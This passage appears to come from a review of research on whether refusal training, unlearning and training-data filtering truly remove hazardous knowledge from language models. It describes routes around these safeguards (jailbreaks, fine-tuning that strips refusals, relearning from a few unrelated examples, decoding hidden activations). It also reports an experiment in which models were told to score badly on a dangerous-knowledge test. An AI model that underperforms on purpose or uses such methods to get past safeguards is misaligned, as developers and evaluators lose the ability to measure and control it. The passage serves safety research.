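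Nasr and colleagues say they discovered the weakness on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and gave the company 90 days to fix it before publishing. They thank OpenAI for working with them to mitigate it but don't describe the fix. A fix that only stopped the prompt from working would have been suppression, since removing the passages from the model would have required changing the weights. The attack didn't work on any of the other commercial models they tested.

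This evidence concerns text that the model could recite. An answer to a forbidden question usually draws on many documents, and its wording may be new each time, so the experiment can't directly test whether such answers survive refusal training.

### Refused answers in the internal states

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) looked for refused answers inside three small open-weight chat models. They asked for figures that the models tended not to give, such as the average IQ in a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation, and used jailbreaks to get answers. The numbers may well be baseless, but the researchers only wanted to know which numbers the models would give and whether those could be found inside the models beforehand.

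They then gave each model a neutral sentence that did little more than name the country or occupation, recorded the activations, and fitted a weighted sum of them to predict the jailbroken answers. In the largest model, with 9 billion weights, the correlation between predictions and answers on examples left out of the fitting was around 0.7 for most questions about occupations and above 0.9 for some, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was clearly lower in the two smaller models, though often still around 0.6.

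The researchers also fitted the weighted sum on the pretrained versions of these models, which had not learned to refuse. It often predicted the chat models' jailbroken answers about as well as before, so refusal training had evidently left much of the relevant internal structure unchanged. It did much worse on questions about political figures and invented names.

The correlation can be high even if the model doesn't store an IQ figure for each country. The weighted sum may reflect a country's wealth or region, which the model uses to make up a number when a jailbreak forces it to answer. In that case the information is latent, and a developer would have no single fact to remove.

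Shrivastava and Holtzman also had the models compare up to 15,000 pairs of countries, occupations or people, and in several cases the rankings agreed well with the predicted numbers. They warn that a suppressed association could therefore influence other answers. For example, a model that links an occupation with low intelligence might recommend easier courses to someone who works in it. The comparisons are weaker evidence, because the researchers had to jailbreak the models to get them too.

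### When the hidden signal does fade

Training a model not to give an answer can damage the information behind it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, using tiny networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They trained the networks to stop reporting one feature, B, and measured how well the output still distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it. Their measure is the probability that a random input with B scores higher than a random input without B, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

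In 100 networks whose compression stage the researchers had frozen, the training reduced this score to 0.505. They then reset the single number in each network that controls how easily the output for B switches on, and the score rose to 0.815. The signal was still present after the training, but just below the level at which the output responds.

When the compression stage could also learn during suppression, resetting the same number now gave only 0.501, and a simple program that read the compressed numbers directly reached only 0.511. More flexible programs still found traces of B. Samanta and colleagues show that training the network on its other 15 outputs alone can weaken B, because the features share limited space.

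Refusal training also changes a model's weights, so it might weaken some of the withheld knowledge. But a large language model has much more room than four numbers provide, and the UK AI Security Institute got accurate answers from jailbroken models, which suggests that the loss is usually small.

### How fine-tuning removes refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even if the person doing it doesn't intend to. Developers still struggle with this. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (November 2026) describes models that refuse far fewer harmful prompts after fine-tuning for a particular field.

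Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data is harmless. If a company fine-tunes a model on summaries of contracts and the model then starts answering questions about explosives, it can't have learned the answers from the summaries. It must have learned them in earlier training.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why fine-tuning weakens refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning gradually distorts the internal patterns that refusals depend on, and proposes a method that protects them. In tests on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, attacks succeeded about as often after fine-tuning with this method as before. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) attributes part of the problem to model components that contribute to both refusals and made-up statements. When fine-tuning reduces the activity of these components to improve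 accuracy on the new task, refusals weaken too.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* proposes copying the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights without retraining. This would restore the refusals but would not remove any knowledge from the model, so anyone with the weights could remove the refusals again by fine-tuning.

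Getting a model to stop refusing doesn't prove that it still has dangerous knowledge, because its answers may be wrong. Tests of refusals often count only whether the model complies. To find out what the model can do, a tester has to check its answers, which is easier with a version that doesn't refuse.

### Helpful-only versions

A model gets no marks for exam questions it refuses to answer, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI had this problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical laboratory skills involved in creating biological threats. Astra answered 38 correctly, a score of 63.33%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%, or 54 answers. Experts set the benchmark at 80%, so whether Astra exceeds it depends on how the 16 withheld answers are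 counted.

OpenAI treats the 90% as a cautious upper limit. The true figure is probably a little lower. Astra was right on 38 of the 44 questions it answered. If it had done equally well on the other 16, its score would have been about 86%.

OpenAI has trained its models to refuse many requests about more advanced biological design. The company also tests a helpful-only model in this area, a version made without refusal training. The table compares the two versions on three new tests that use unpublished laboratory data.

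| Task | Astra | Helpful-only version | OpenAI's provisional danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how mutations change a human protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Predict which animal cells bat coronaviruses can enter (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predict how viruses of bacteria evolve (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tasks and slightly worse on the third, and neither version reached a threshold. Refusals apparently hid little or no ability in these tests. OpenAI used relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so the tasks may have triggered few refusals from Astra.

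SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that also tested Astra's safeguards, used a helpful-only version for a more sensitive test called Advanced Screening Evasion. The model produced the first response SecureBio had given full marks on both criteria, although the reviewers doubted that the approach would work efficiently and reliably in practice. OpenAI could hardly have learned this from a model that declined the task.

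These tests show what a model like Astra can do without refusals. They don't prove that the released Astra has exactly the same knowledge, because the helpful-only version has different weights, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it made them. Both versions probably come from the same pretrained model and so started with the same knowledge, but later training may have changed it. Jailbreaks that hardly reduce a model's abilities, such as OpenAI's own for GPT-5.6 Sol, are more direct evidence because they work on the same weights that produce the refusals.

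OpenAI also describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompts, more fine-tuning or longer attempts might reveal more capability. In a separate experiment, it told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. The instruction didn't change the weights, so a lower score alone doesn't show that a developer has removed any knowledge from a model.

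### When suppression is enough

A company that offers a model only through a monitored chat service can argue that information does no harm if it never reaches a user. Bogen and colleagues think suppression is often what people really want. They compare suppression to a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on the "right to be forgotten". The court expected Google to hide certain links from people who searched for a person's name in the EU, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data.

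Suppression also lets a company give some users information that it withholds from others. OpenAI's trusted access programmes could not work if the model had lost the knowledge. A safeguard may also need the same information that it blocks. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a filter for pictures of Spiderman, which must have learned what Spiderman looks like. Even if a developer removed that information from the image model, the filter could still contain it.

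Developers may still need to suppress a model's outputs after removing material from its training data. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures include personal photographs in which he appears.

The main assumption behind the argument for suppression is that everyone who uses the model has to go through the company's service. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of OpenAI's outer safeguards. OpenAI now encrypts its saved copies of Astra's weights, called checkpoints, and has tightened internal access to them.

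The safeguards also have to work well enough for the kind of harm in question, which is harder if a single answer can do the damage. The company has to keep them running for as long as it offers the model and extend them to every product that uses it. Finally, the argument assumes that withheld information doesn't harm the answers the model does give, which Shrivastava and Holtzman's comparisons give reason to doubt.

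When a company releases a model's weights, it gives up control of the service these safeguards depend on. Anyone can run the model on their own computer, without a classifier or an account that OpenAI could ban. As Bogen and colleagues point out, an open-weight model can't enforce outer safeguards on its own, so each developer who builds a product with it has to add them. Someone with bad intentions will leave them out.

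Such a person can also do everything in the telephone number test. They can try as many prompts as they like, read or change the activations, and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. The developer may find out about a weakness but can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. In 2023, OpenAI had 90 days to protect ChatGPT's users from the attack Nasr and colleagues had discovered. If the weights had been public, nobody could have stopped people from using the attack on their own copies.

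## Removing knowledge after training

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can disable its refusals, but they can't extract knowledge that the weights don't hold. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. Much of the early interest came from privacy law, which can require a company to delete someone's data. Retraining the model from scratch without the data would remove its influence, but this is too expensive to repeat for every request, so researchers look for a cheaper way to get nearly the same result.

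### A forget set and a retain set

The developer collects two bodies of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. A training program then adjusts the weights to minimise

total = F + α × R

F is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and R is low when it still does well on the retain set. The developer chooses α. If α is large, the model keeps its abilities but may forget little. The model may lose abilities the developer wanted to keep if α is small, because the same weights serve many purposes.

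A forget set can cover one person's medical record completely, but knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon is scattered over thousands of papers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, therefore wanted a method to remove a whole subject after training on samples of it. Their forget sets were biology papers and documents from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They used Wikipedia articles as the retain set. The harmless texts they had collected on biology and computer security worked less well for this, because a model could relearn from them what it was supposed to lose.

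### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. In pretraining, the program lowers the penalty −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Gradient ascent raises this penalty on the forget set, so

F = average of ln p over the forget set

At each step, the program computes p for the tokens of a forget passage, works out how each weight affects the penalty, and shifts the weights slightly to raise the penalty. Usually it also lowers the penalty for a retain passage at the same time, a combination known as gradient difference.

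The penalty has no upper limit. It is 0.7 when p is 0.5, 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 13.8 when p is one in a million, so the program can keep increasing it long after the model has stopped producing the passage, which can wreck the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment in which plain gradient ascent raised a small model's perplexity to around 10⁷¹. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. A model that guessed at random would score about 50,000, the size of its vocabulary.

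*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a gentler method, usually called NPO. Preference training normally shows a model a better and a worse answer. NPO keeps only the worse one, which is the text to forget:

F = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

p is the probability of the whole answer, p₀ is its probability under the original model, and the developer chooses β. F can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's greater stability to this kind of lower limit.

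NPO pushes the answer's probability down 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times as hard as gradient ascent does, where r = p/p₀. At the start, r is 1 and the two methods push equally hard. With β = 1, NPO pushes only about 2% as hard once the answer has become 100 times less likely. If β is close to zero, the push hardly weakens and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

Both methods lower the probability of particular wordings. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. Shankar and colleagues describe a "squeezing effect", in which much of the probability moves to paraphrases of the text the model was meant to forget. The model then stops reciting the original sentence but can still convey its meaning.

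### Misdirecting the activations

Li and colleagues intervened earlier in the computation, by changing the model's activations. Their method is known as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), although one edition of the paper describes a variant called contrastive unlearn tuning (CUT), which also changes activations.

1. The program keeps a frozen copy of the original model and selects one layer.
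2. It sets a target for the activations on forget passages. RMU uses a random target. CUT first asks the frozen model to act as a novice in a subject and then as an expert, and subtracts the second set of activations from the first to get a "novice" direction h. Its target is a₀ + c × h, where a₀ is the original activation and c sets the distance.
3. F is the squared distance between the new activations and the target.
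4. R is the squared distance between the new and the original activations on retain passages, so that these change as little as possible.
5. The program updates only the selected layer and the two before it.

In a toy model with two numbers per token, if a₀ is (5, 2), h is (−1, 0) and c is 4, the target is (1, 2). F falls from 16 to 0 as the model learns to reach that target. The later layers still work as before, but on a dangerous subject they receive activations that don't fit the text, so they can't produce the right answer from them.

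### How researchers score success

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark to test this. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in the edition that describes CUT, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous information or a component of it, because a public list of the most dangerous facts would help attackers. The researchers held back 122 sensitive biology questions. Models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests the public questions are a reasonable substitute.

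Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. A successful method should bring WMDP scores close to that level without lowering scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The table shows CUT's results on two open-weight models.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, after unlearning | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
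| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, after unlearning | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

The average MMLU score dropped only slightly, and scores on college biology stayed about the same. But scores on virology and computer security fell sharply, so the method also removed introductory material that students and defenders need. The researchers didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh such damage.

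A model that knows nothing would score 25%, but so would a model that always picks "A" if the correct answers are spread evenly. The scoring program picks whichever of the four letters has the highest probability, ignoring all other outputs. Unlearning might shift nearly all the probability to gibberish and scramble the order of the four tiny values that remain. The score would then be close to 25% even if the model could still recover the answer in another way.

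Li and colleagues were aware of the problem and made two further checks. They trained simple programs to read the correct option from the model's activations, which did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated jailbreak search on one question from each subject. The search got the answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. The result was encouraging, but the search covered only two questions and one kind of attack. Some of the same researchers later used handwritten jailbreaks to get hazardous information out of a model treated with RMU.

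The multiple-choice score is still popular, though. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses WMDP accuracy to show that its method causes more forgetting than RMU.

### Relearning

If unlearning removes a model's knowledge of a subject, the model should need retraining on that subject to regain it. Shankar and colleagues cite work by Łucki and colleagues, who took a model treated with the unlearning method RMU and restored most of its hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on as few as 10 unrelated examples. Those examples could not have taught the model virology, so the knowledge must have survived unlearning. In another test, Łucki and colleagues removed certain directions from an unlearned model's activations, using a method similar to one other researchers had used to disable refusals. This raised the model's biology score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

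Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned relearning into a systematic test. They start from a strict definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, a model that had completely unlearned the year should have ended up with weights that look no different. In the notation of information theory,

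I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the original weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the answer. The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. They chose facts that don't help with one another, such as the years of separate events in the 20th century. Anything the model regained on the 157 must therefore have been in its weights all along. They compared it with the original model after the same retraining:

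recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using facts from dates, MMLU questions and WMDP questions that didn't overlap. They tried to remove the facts with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. When the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on other material, the recovery rate for facts from pretraining was at least 88%.

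The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, for example, the unlearned model would score 53% after the attack, while guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 42%. Even so, the unlearned model would have regained about four-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem either. With RMU, most of the dates remained recoverable even when the unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%.

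Knowledge from fine-tuning was easier to remove. Deeb and Roger taught the model the birth years of invented people and then made it unlearn them. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers kept the recovery rate below 35%, not far above guessing, though RMU still did poorly. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% after retraining, which confirms that the facts can't be inferred from one another. Many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts, so their results may look better than those for dangerous knowledge, which mostly comes from pretraining.

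A method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass this test, because retraining on some facts wouldn't uncover the others. The test also doesn't cover skills such as programming, which can't easily be divided into independent facts.

### Patching activations between models

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) looks for knowledge that survives unlearning, without retraining. The method requires three models: the full model, which learned everything; the retain model, which never saw the forget set; and the unlearned model, which is the full model after unlearning.

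All three read the same question and answer, perhaps about where an invented author was born. The researchers copy the retain model's activations at one layer into the full model, at the points where it is about to predict the answer, and let the full model finish the computation. If that layer normally carries knowledge of the birthplace, the full model now does worse. They then repeat this with activations from the unlearned model and compare the two drops in the logarithm of the answer's probability:

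erasure at a layer = drop with the unlearned model / drop with the retain model

If activations from the retain model cause a drop of 2.0 and those from the unlearned model cause a drop of 0.5, the erasure is 0.25, so the full model can still use most of what the unlearned model holds. Averaging the erasure over layers, with more weight on those that carry more of the knowledge, gives a depth score from 0 (intact) to 1 (as if the model had never seen the data).

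To validate the score, the researchers applied it to 30 models trained on the forget set and 30 that weren't. It correctly ranked 97.1% of pairs containing one model from each group, more than any of the 19 other measures they compared. A threshold of 0.77 best separated the groups. They also scored 150 unlearned models, produced by eight methods with different settings.

One method trained models to say "I don't know". In one such model, yes-or-no questions had an average depth score of 0.62, but names, titles and other facts scored below 0.05. The training had changed the model's answers, but the full model could still recover nearly all the information about the authors from it.

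The main tests used a model with only 1 billion weights, and all of them used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors that the models learned about through fine-tuning. If Deeb and Roger are right that such knowledge is easier to remove, the same methods would probably score lower on knowledge from pretraining.

### What outputs reveal and what hidden states retain

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how an answer can disappear from a model's output but remain inside the model. For each prediction, the final layer turns the model's activations into a score for every possible token, and the program converts the scores into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get about 73% and 27%, the same as with scores of 7 and 6.

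If the final layer responds to some direction in the activations by adding the same amount to every score, movement in that direction has no effect on the output. The model could store a secret there without ever showing it. Under simplifying assumptions, including random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, Reisizadeh and colleagues prove two separate bounds:

information in the activations ≥ ½ × ln(1 + N/τ²)

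information in the output ≤ ε² × V

V measures how much the activations vary with the secret along this direction, and N is a related measure that equals V if the variation is normally distributed. The noise has variance τ², and ε measures how far the final layer departs from adding the same amount to every score. Suppose N and V are both 9, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01. The activations reveal at least 1.7 bits about the secret, and the output reveals at most about 0.001 bits. Training could reduce ε further without changing the 1.7-bit bound.

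The theorem shows that a model can hide information in this way, but it doesn't establish whether unlearned models do. To find out, the researchers trained a small decoder for each layer of several unlearned models to produce answers from that layer's activations. They used 80% of the forget questions for training and the rest for testing. When asked which year a news story mentioned, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004. The decoder for a layer shortly before the output gave the correct answer, 2005.

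They also rewrote the WMDP biology questions so that the decoder had to answer in its own words. After gradient difference or NPO, the models' own answers contained almost nothing hazardous, but the decoders still recovered a substantial amount. RMU had looked best on the multiple-choice test, with a score of 31.2% compared with 42.5% for NPO, but the decoders recovered more hazardous information after RMU than after NPO. Multiple-choice scores can therefore rank methods wrongly as well as overstate how much they remove. Some of the decoders' success may come from guesses based on related knowledge, so the amount they recover does not exactly measure what the model has stored.

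*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich et al., 2026) compares a model's activations for a question that names something, such as Harry Potter, with those for the same question without the name. The differences point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. This distinguished known from invented subjects in all ten models tested. After unlearning, the same kind of measurement was related to how much an attacker could recover, but whether more scatter meant more or less recovery depended on the attack. A model that looks safe against one attack may therefore be more exposed to another, which suggests that no single internal score will show whether an attacker can recover the knowledge.

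### Three levels of forgetting

Shankar and colleagues sort unlearning methods into three levels by how deep their effect goes. At the first level, behavioural suppression, the model no longer gives the information in response to ordinary prompts. At the second, its internal representation of the information is weaker, but an attacker may recover part of the information. None of the methods they survey reaches the third level, true forgetting, in which the model behaves and represents information as if it had never seen the forget set.

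*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies methods by what they are meant to do. The table compares both classifications with the depth scores from activation patching.

| Method | Aim, according to Ren and colleagues | Level, according to Shankar and colleagues | Depth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Removal | Behavioural suppression | 0.52 |
| NPO | Removal | Behavioural suppression | 0.62 |
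| RMU | Suppression | Not in their comparison | 0.67 |

Shankar and colleagues point out that gradient ascent, which was meant to undo training, doesn't retrace the original path. The weights result from a long sequence of updates that built on one another, and raising the penalty at the end only starts a new sequence.

RMU is harder to classify. It changes the activations directly, and both this and its depth score suggest the second level. But if ten unrelated examples restore most of the knowledge, RMU offers little more protection than behavioural suppression. NPO's depth score also seems too high for the first level. These scores come from tests of small models on invented authors, and they depend on the settings. A higher learning rate raised NPO's score by 0.2, enough to move it past the 0.77 threshold.

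Shankar and colleagues also use the levels to judge which attackers a method can stop. They consider suppression sufficient against someone who casually types questions, but think only true forgetting can stop an attacker with access to the weights. They conclude that hazardous knowledge requires the third level. That is a sensible standard for an open-weight model, but it may be stricter than necessary for a model available only through a company's service.

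### Distillation into a fresh model

Unlearning works on weights that already contain the unwanted knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to move the wanted abilities into a model that never had that knowledge. The method uses distillation, in which a new "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher". After unlearning, the teacher's outputs no longer display the unwanted knowledge, so the student has little of it to copy, even if some remains hidden in the teacher's weights.

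Their comparison with ordinary fine-tuning shows why starting from random weights matters. They trained a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate an ideal teacher that had never seen it, but a little further fine-tuning still brought the knowledge back. The model had learned to give the right outputs without losing the knowledge itself. A student that started from random weights and imitated an unlearned teacher did not acquire the unwanted abilities.

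Training a student from random weights takes far more computation than unlearning alone, so the researchers also propose a compromise called UNDO. They partly damage a copy of the unlearned model by adding noise to its weights, then repair it by distillation. More noise should destroy more of the hidden knowledge but leave more to repair. They report that this made unlearning more robust on WMDP too. Companies already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models, so some could add an unlearning step beforehand at a modest extra cost.

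The student model is trained on the teacher's outputs, so if those outputs still contain paraphrases of forbidden facts, the student may learn them.

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a method that keeps the original model but trains it against decoders like those in their experiments, to stop them from recovering the forget set from its activations. After a short relearning attack on a set of news articles, a measure of how closely the model could reproduce the text rose to 26.8 with this method and 41.5 with NPO. The original model had scored 56.3. The method therefore slows recovery but doesn't prevent it. The paper reports a 61% improvement in this test over SAM, an earlier method designed to resist relearning, but the scores in its table are 26.8 and 41.3, which is an improvement of 35%.

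### When costly recovery is enough

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require complete removal. If recovering the knowledge takes enough time, skill or money, most attackers will give up or look elsewhere. A similar argument supports using classifiers even though an expert can eventually beat them.

Removing knowledge after training is a weak protection for open-weight models. An attacker can fairly cheaply retrain a model with 8 billion weights on 628 short questions, and the retrained copy answers freely. This attack requires some correct facts on the subject, but Łucki and colleagues succeeded without any.

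The argument for unlearning is stronger for a service like ChatGPT, whose users can't read the activations or copy the weights. Unlearning could add a layer of protection behind the refusals and classifiers. It might also fail in different cases than they do, since a jailbreak that gets the model to comply doesn't necessarily enable it to use scrambled activations.

However, ordinary prompting can still recover a good deal. In one test on the invented authors, Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 64 answers to each question instead of one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the leakage score for the NPO model rose from 18.6 to 75.9, not much below the original model's 84.3. For RMU it rose from 17.4 to 96.7. An attacker who doesn't know the right answer would still have to find it among the 64, which is easy if they can check each one but risky if checking means trying it in a laboratory.

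The benefit of unlearning also has to justify the loss of useful knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved virologists and security specialists. The loss would still affect students with questions about introductory virology.

### Unlearning and ChatGPT

None of these works shows that OpenAI has used unlearning on the models behind ChatGPT. The closest case came in 2023, when the Italian data protection authority suspended the service. Shankar and colleagues report that OpenAI responded by introducing ways for users to have data erased. They connect this with unlearning obligations, but they describe a procedure for users, not a change to the weights.

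OpenAI's results suggest that its recent models have not unlearned what WMDP covers. In its experiment on deliberate underperformance, the models scored 84.8% on the test before OpenAI told them to do badly, higher than either of Li and colleagues' models scored before unlearning. OpenAI's trusted access programmes also rely on that knowledge, since they apply different rules to the same model. Li and colleagues' arrangement would require OpenAI to run two models.

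## Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text before pretraining, whereas unlearning starts with a model that has already learned it. If the filter catches all of the material and the model can't infer it from the remaining text, jailbreaks and fine-tuning on unrelated text can't recover it. But the developer has to choose what to remove before the most expensive stage of training, and correcting a bad choice means training a new model.

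### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the AI research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford filtered training data in two stages. They were trying to train models that lack the biology knowledge covered by WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that researchers also use to score unlearning.

1. A language model read papers related to the unwanted biology and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. A program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents in the main training collection passed this check and needed no further review.
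2. A small classifier estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted material. The program dropped documents that scored above a chosen threshold.

The labelled examples for the classifier were nearly all scientific papers, but the web also contains lectures, news and exam questions, so the researchers had a model rewrite papers in these forms and added the rewritten versions to the examples. Running both stages on all the training data increased total computation by only 0.83%.

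The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the term search had caught. This removed 8.42% of the main collection and 9.36% of the documents for a shorter final phase, which contained more scientific and instructional text. The weak filter treated the main collection the same way but used the classifier in the final phase, where it dropped 4.96%.

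Both filters removed a lot of harmless text. The weak filter dropped a document if the classifier put the probability that it was unwanted at just over 1% or higher. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier catches 98% of the unwanted documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are unwanted. With a threshold of 50%, the two stages together would have dropped less than 1% of the main collection but let through more of the unwanted biology.

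O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the training data. They also applied circuit breaking to finished models. Like RMU, this safeguard scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

### What the filtered models knew

Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a further test, the model scored each option separately, so it couldn't compare them.

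| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU (academic knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

The strong filter removed the models' whole advantage over guessing when they scored the answers separately, but on the multiple-choice questions even the better filter removed only half of it. Some of the remaining advantage may come from test-taking tricks that the researchers failed to screen out, and some from conclusions the models could draw from the biology left in the training data.

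The general scores changed little. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from a seven-point gain on one reading test, so it is hardly evidence that filtering improves models.

All of these models were fairly weak. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, and OpenAI's recent models score far higher on WMDP.

### Teaching the material back

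O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about the biology left out of their training data, using 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected only by safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards of that kind usually fail within several hundred steps.

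Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, much as unrelated examples had undone RMU, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biology.

The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At a hypothetical $3 per chip per hour, that would cost about $100. The researchers expect attackers to have more trouble collecting good material, and point to the high cost of making WMDP. The papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public database, so an attacker might mainly need to know which ones to choose, but material on real weapons could be much harder to assemble.

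*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering protects models trained on protein sequences less than models trained on text. Relatively little fine-tuning reversed the filter's effect. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that missing information alone explains the results of O'Brien and colleagues, and argues that safe data can still support a harmful task.

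Developers may be able to make relearning slower still. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining instead of afterwards. Gradient ascent actively pushes the model away from medical knowledge. With a model of one billion weights, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as after filtering alone to match an unfiltered model.

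### When the prompt supplies the answer

A model trained on filtered data can still use information given in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when the prompt included the abstract.

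Circuit breaking helped here because it impaired the models' ability to use the biology in the prompt. Adding it to a filtered model also improved resistance to prompts containing sample questions with answers and to direct changes to the activations. The combination performed best overall, but no version resisted an attacker who fine-tuned the model on the papers and then put the relevant abstract in the prompt.

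The researchers also tried to teach the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the papers to include errors, then mixed the altered papers into the final phase of training. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and in many cases the models' scores on the unwanted biology went up. The researchers suspect that the false papers still taught the models enough about biological concepts to improve their guesses on the tests.

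Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on filtering, later warned on LessWrong that filtering alone can't make open-weight models safe. He thinks aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but won't keep working as models become more capable.

### Anthropic's filters

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers built six classifiers and first compared them on documents that a language model had written for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written instructions, did best but was too expensive to run on all the training data. A much smaller fine-tuned model did almost as well.

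The ranking did not hold for real training data. When the researchers used Claude to recheck the small classifier's results, the filtered model scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered one. They suggest that real web documents may have differed too much from the artificial ones. They therefore used the small classifier alone.

With this filter, the model's score on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Its scores on the general tests, which included harmless chemistry and biology, did not fall significantly. Anthropic did not test whether fine-tuning or information in the prompt would restore what the filter had removed.

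### Filtering words instead of documents

A document can contain two dangerous sentences and ten pages of useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. In one version, the model could read the unwanted tokens as context but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced those tokens.

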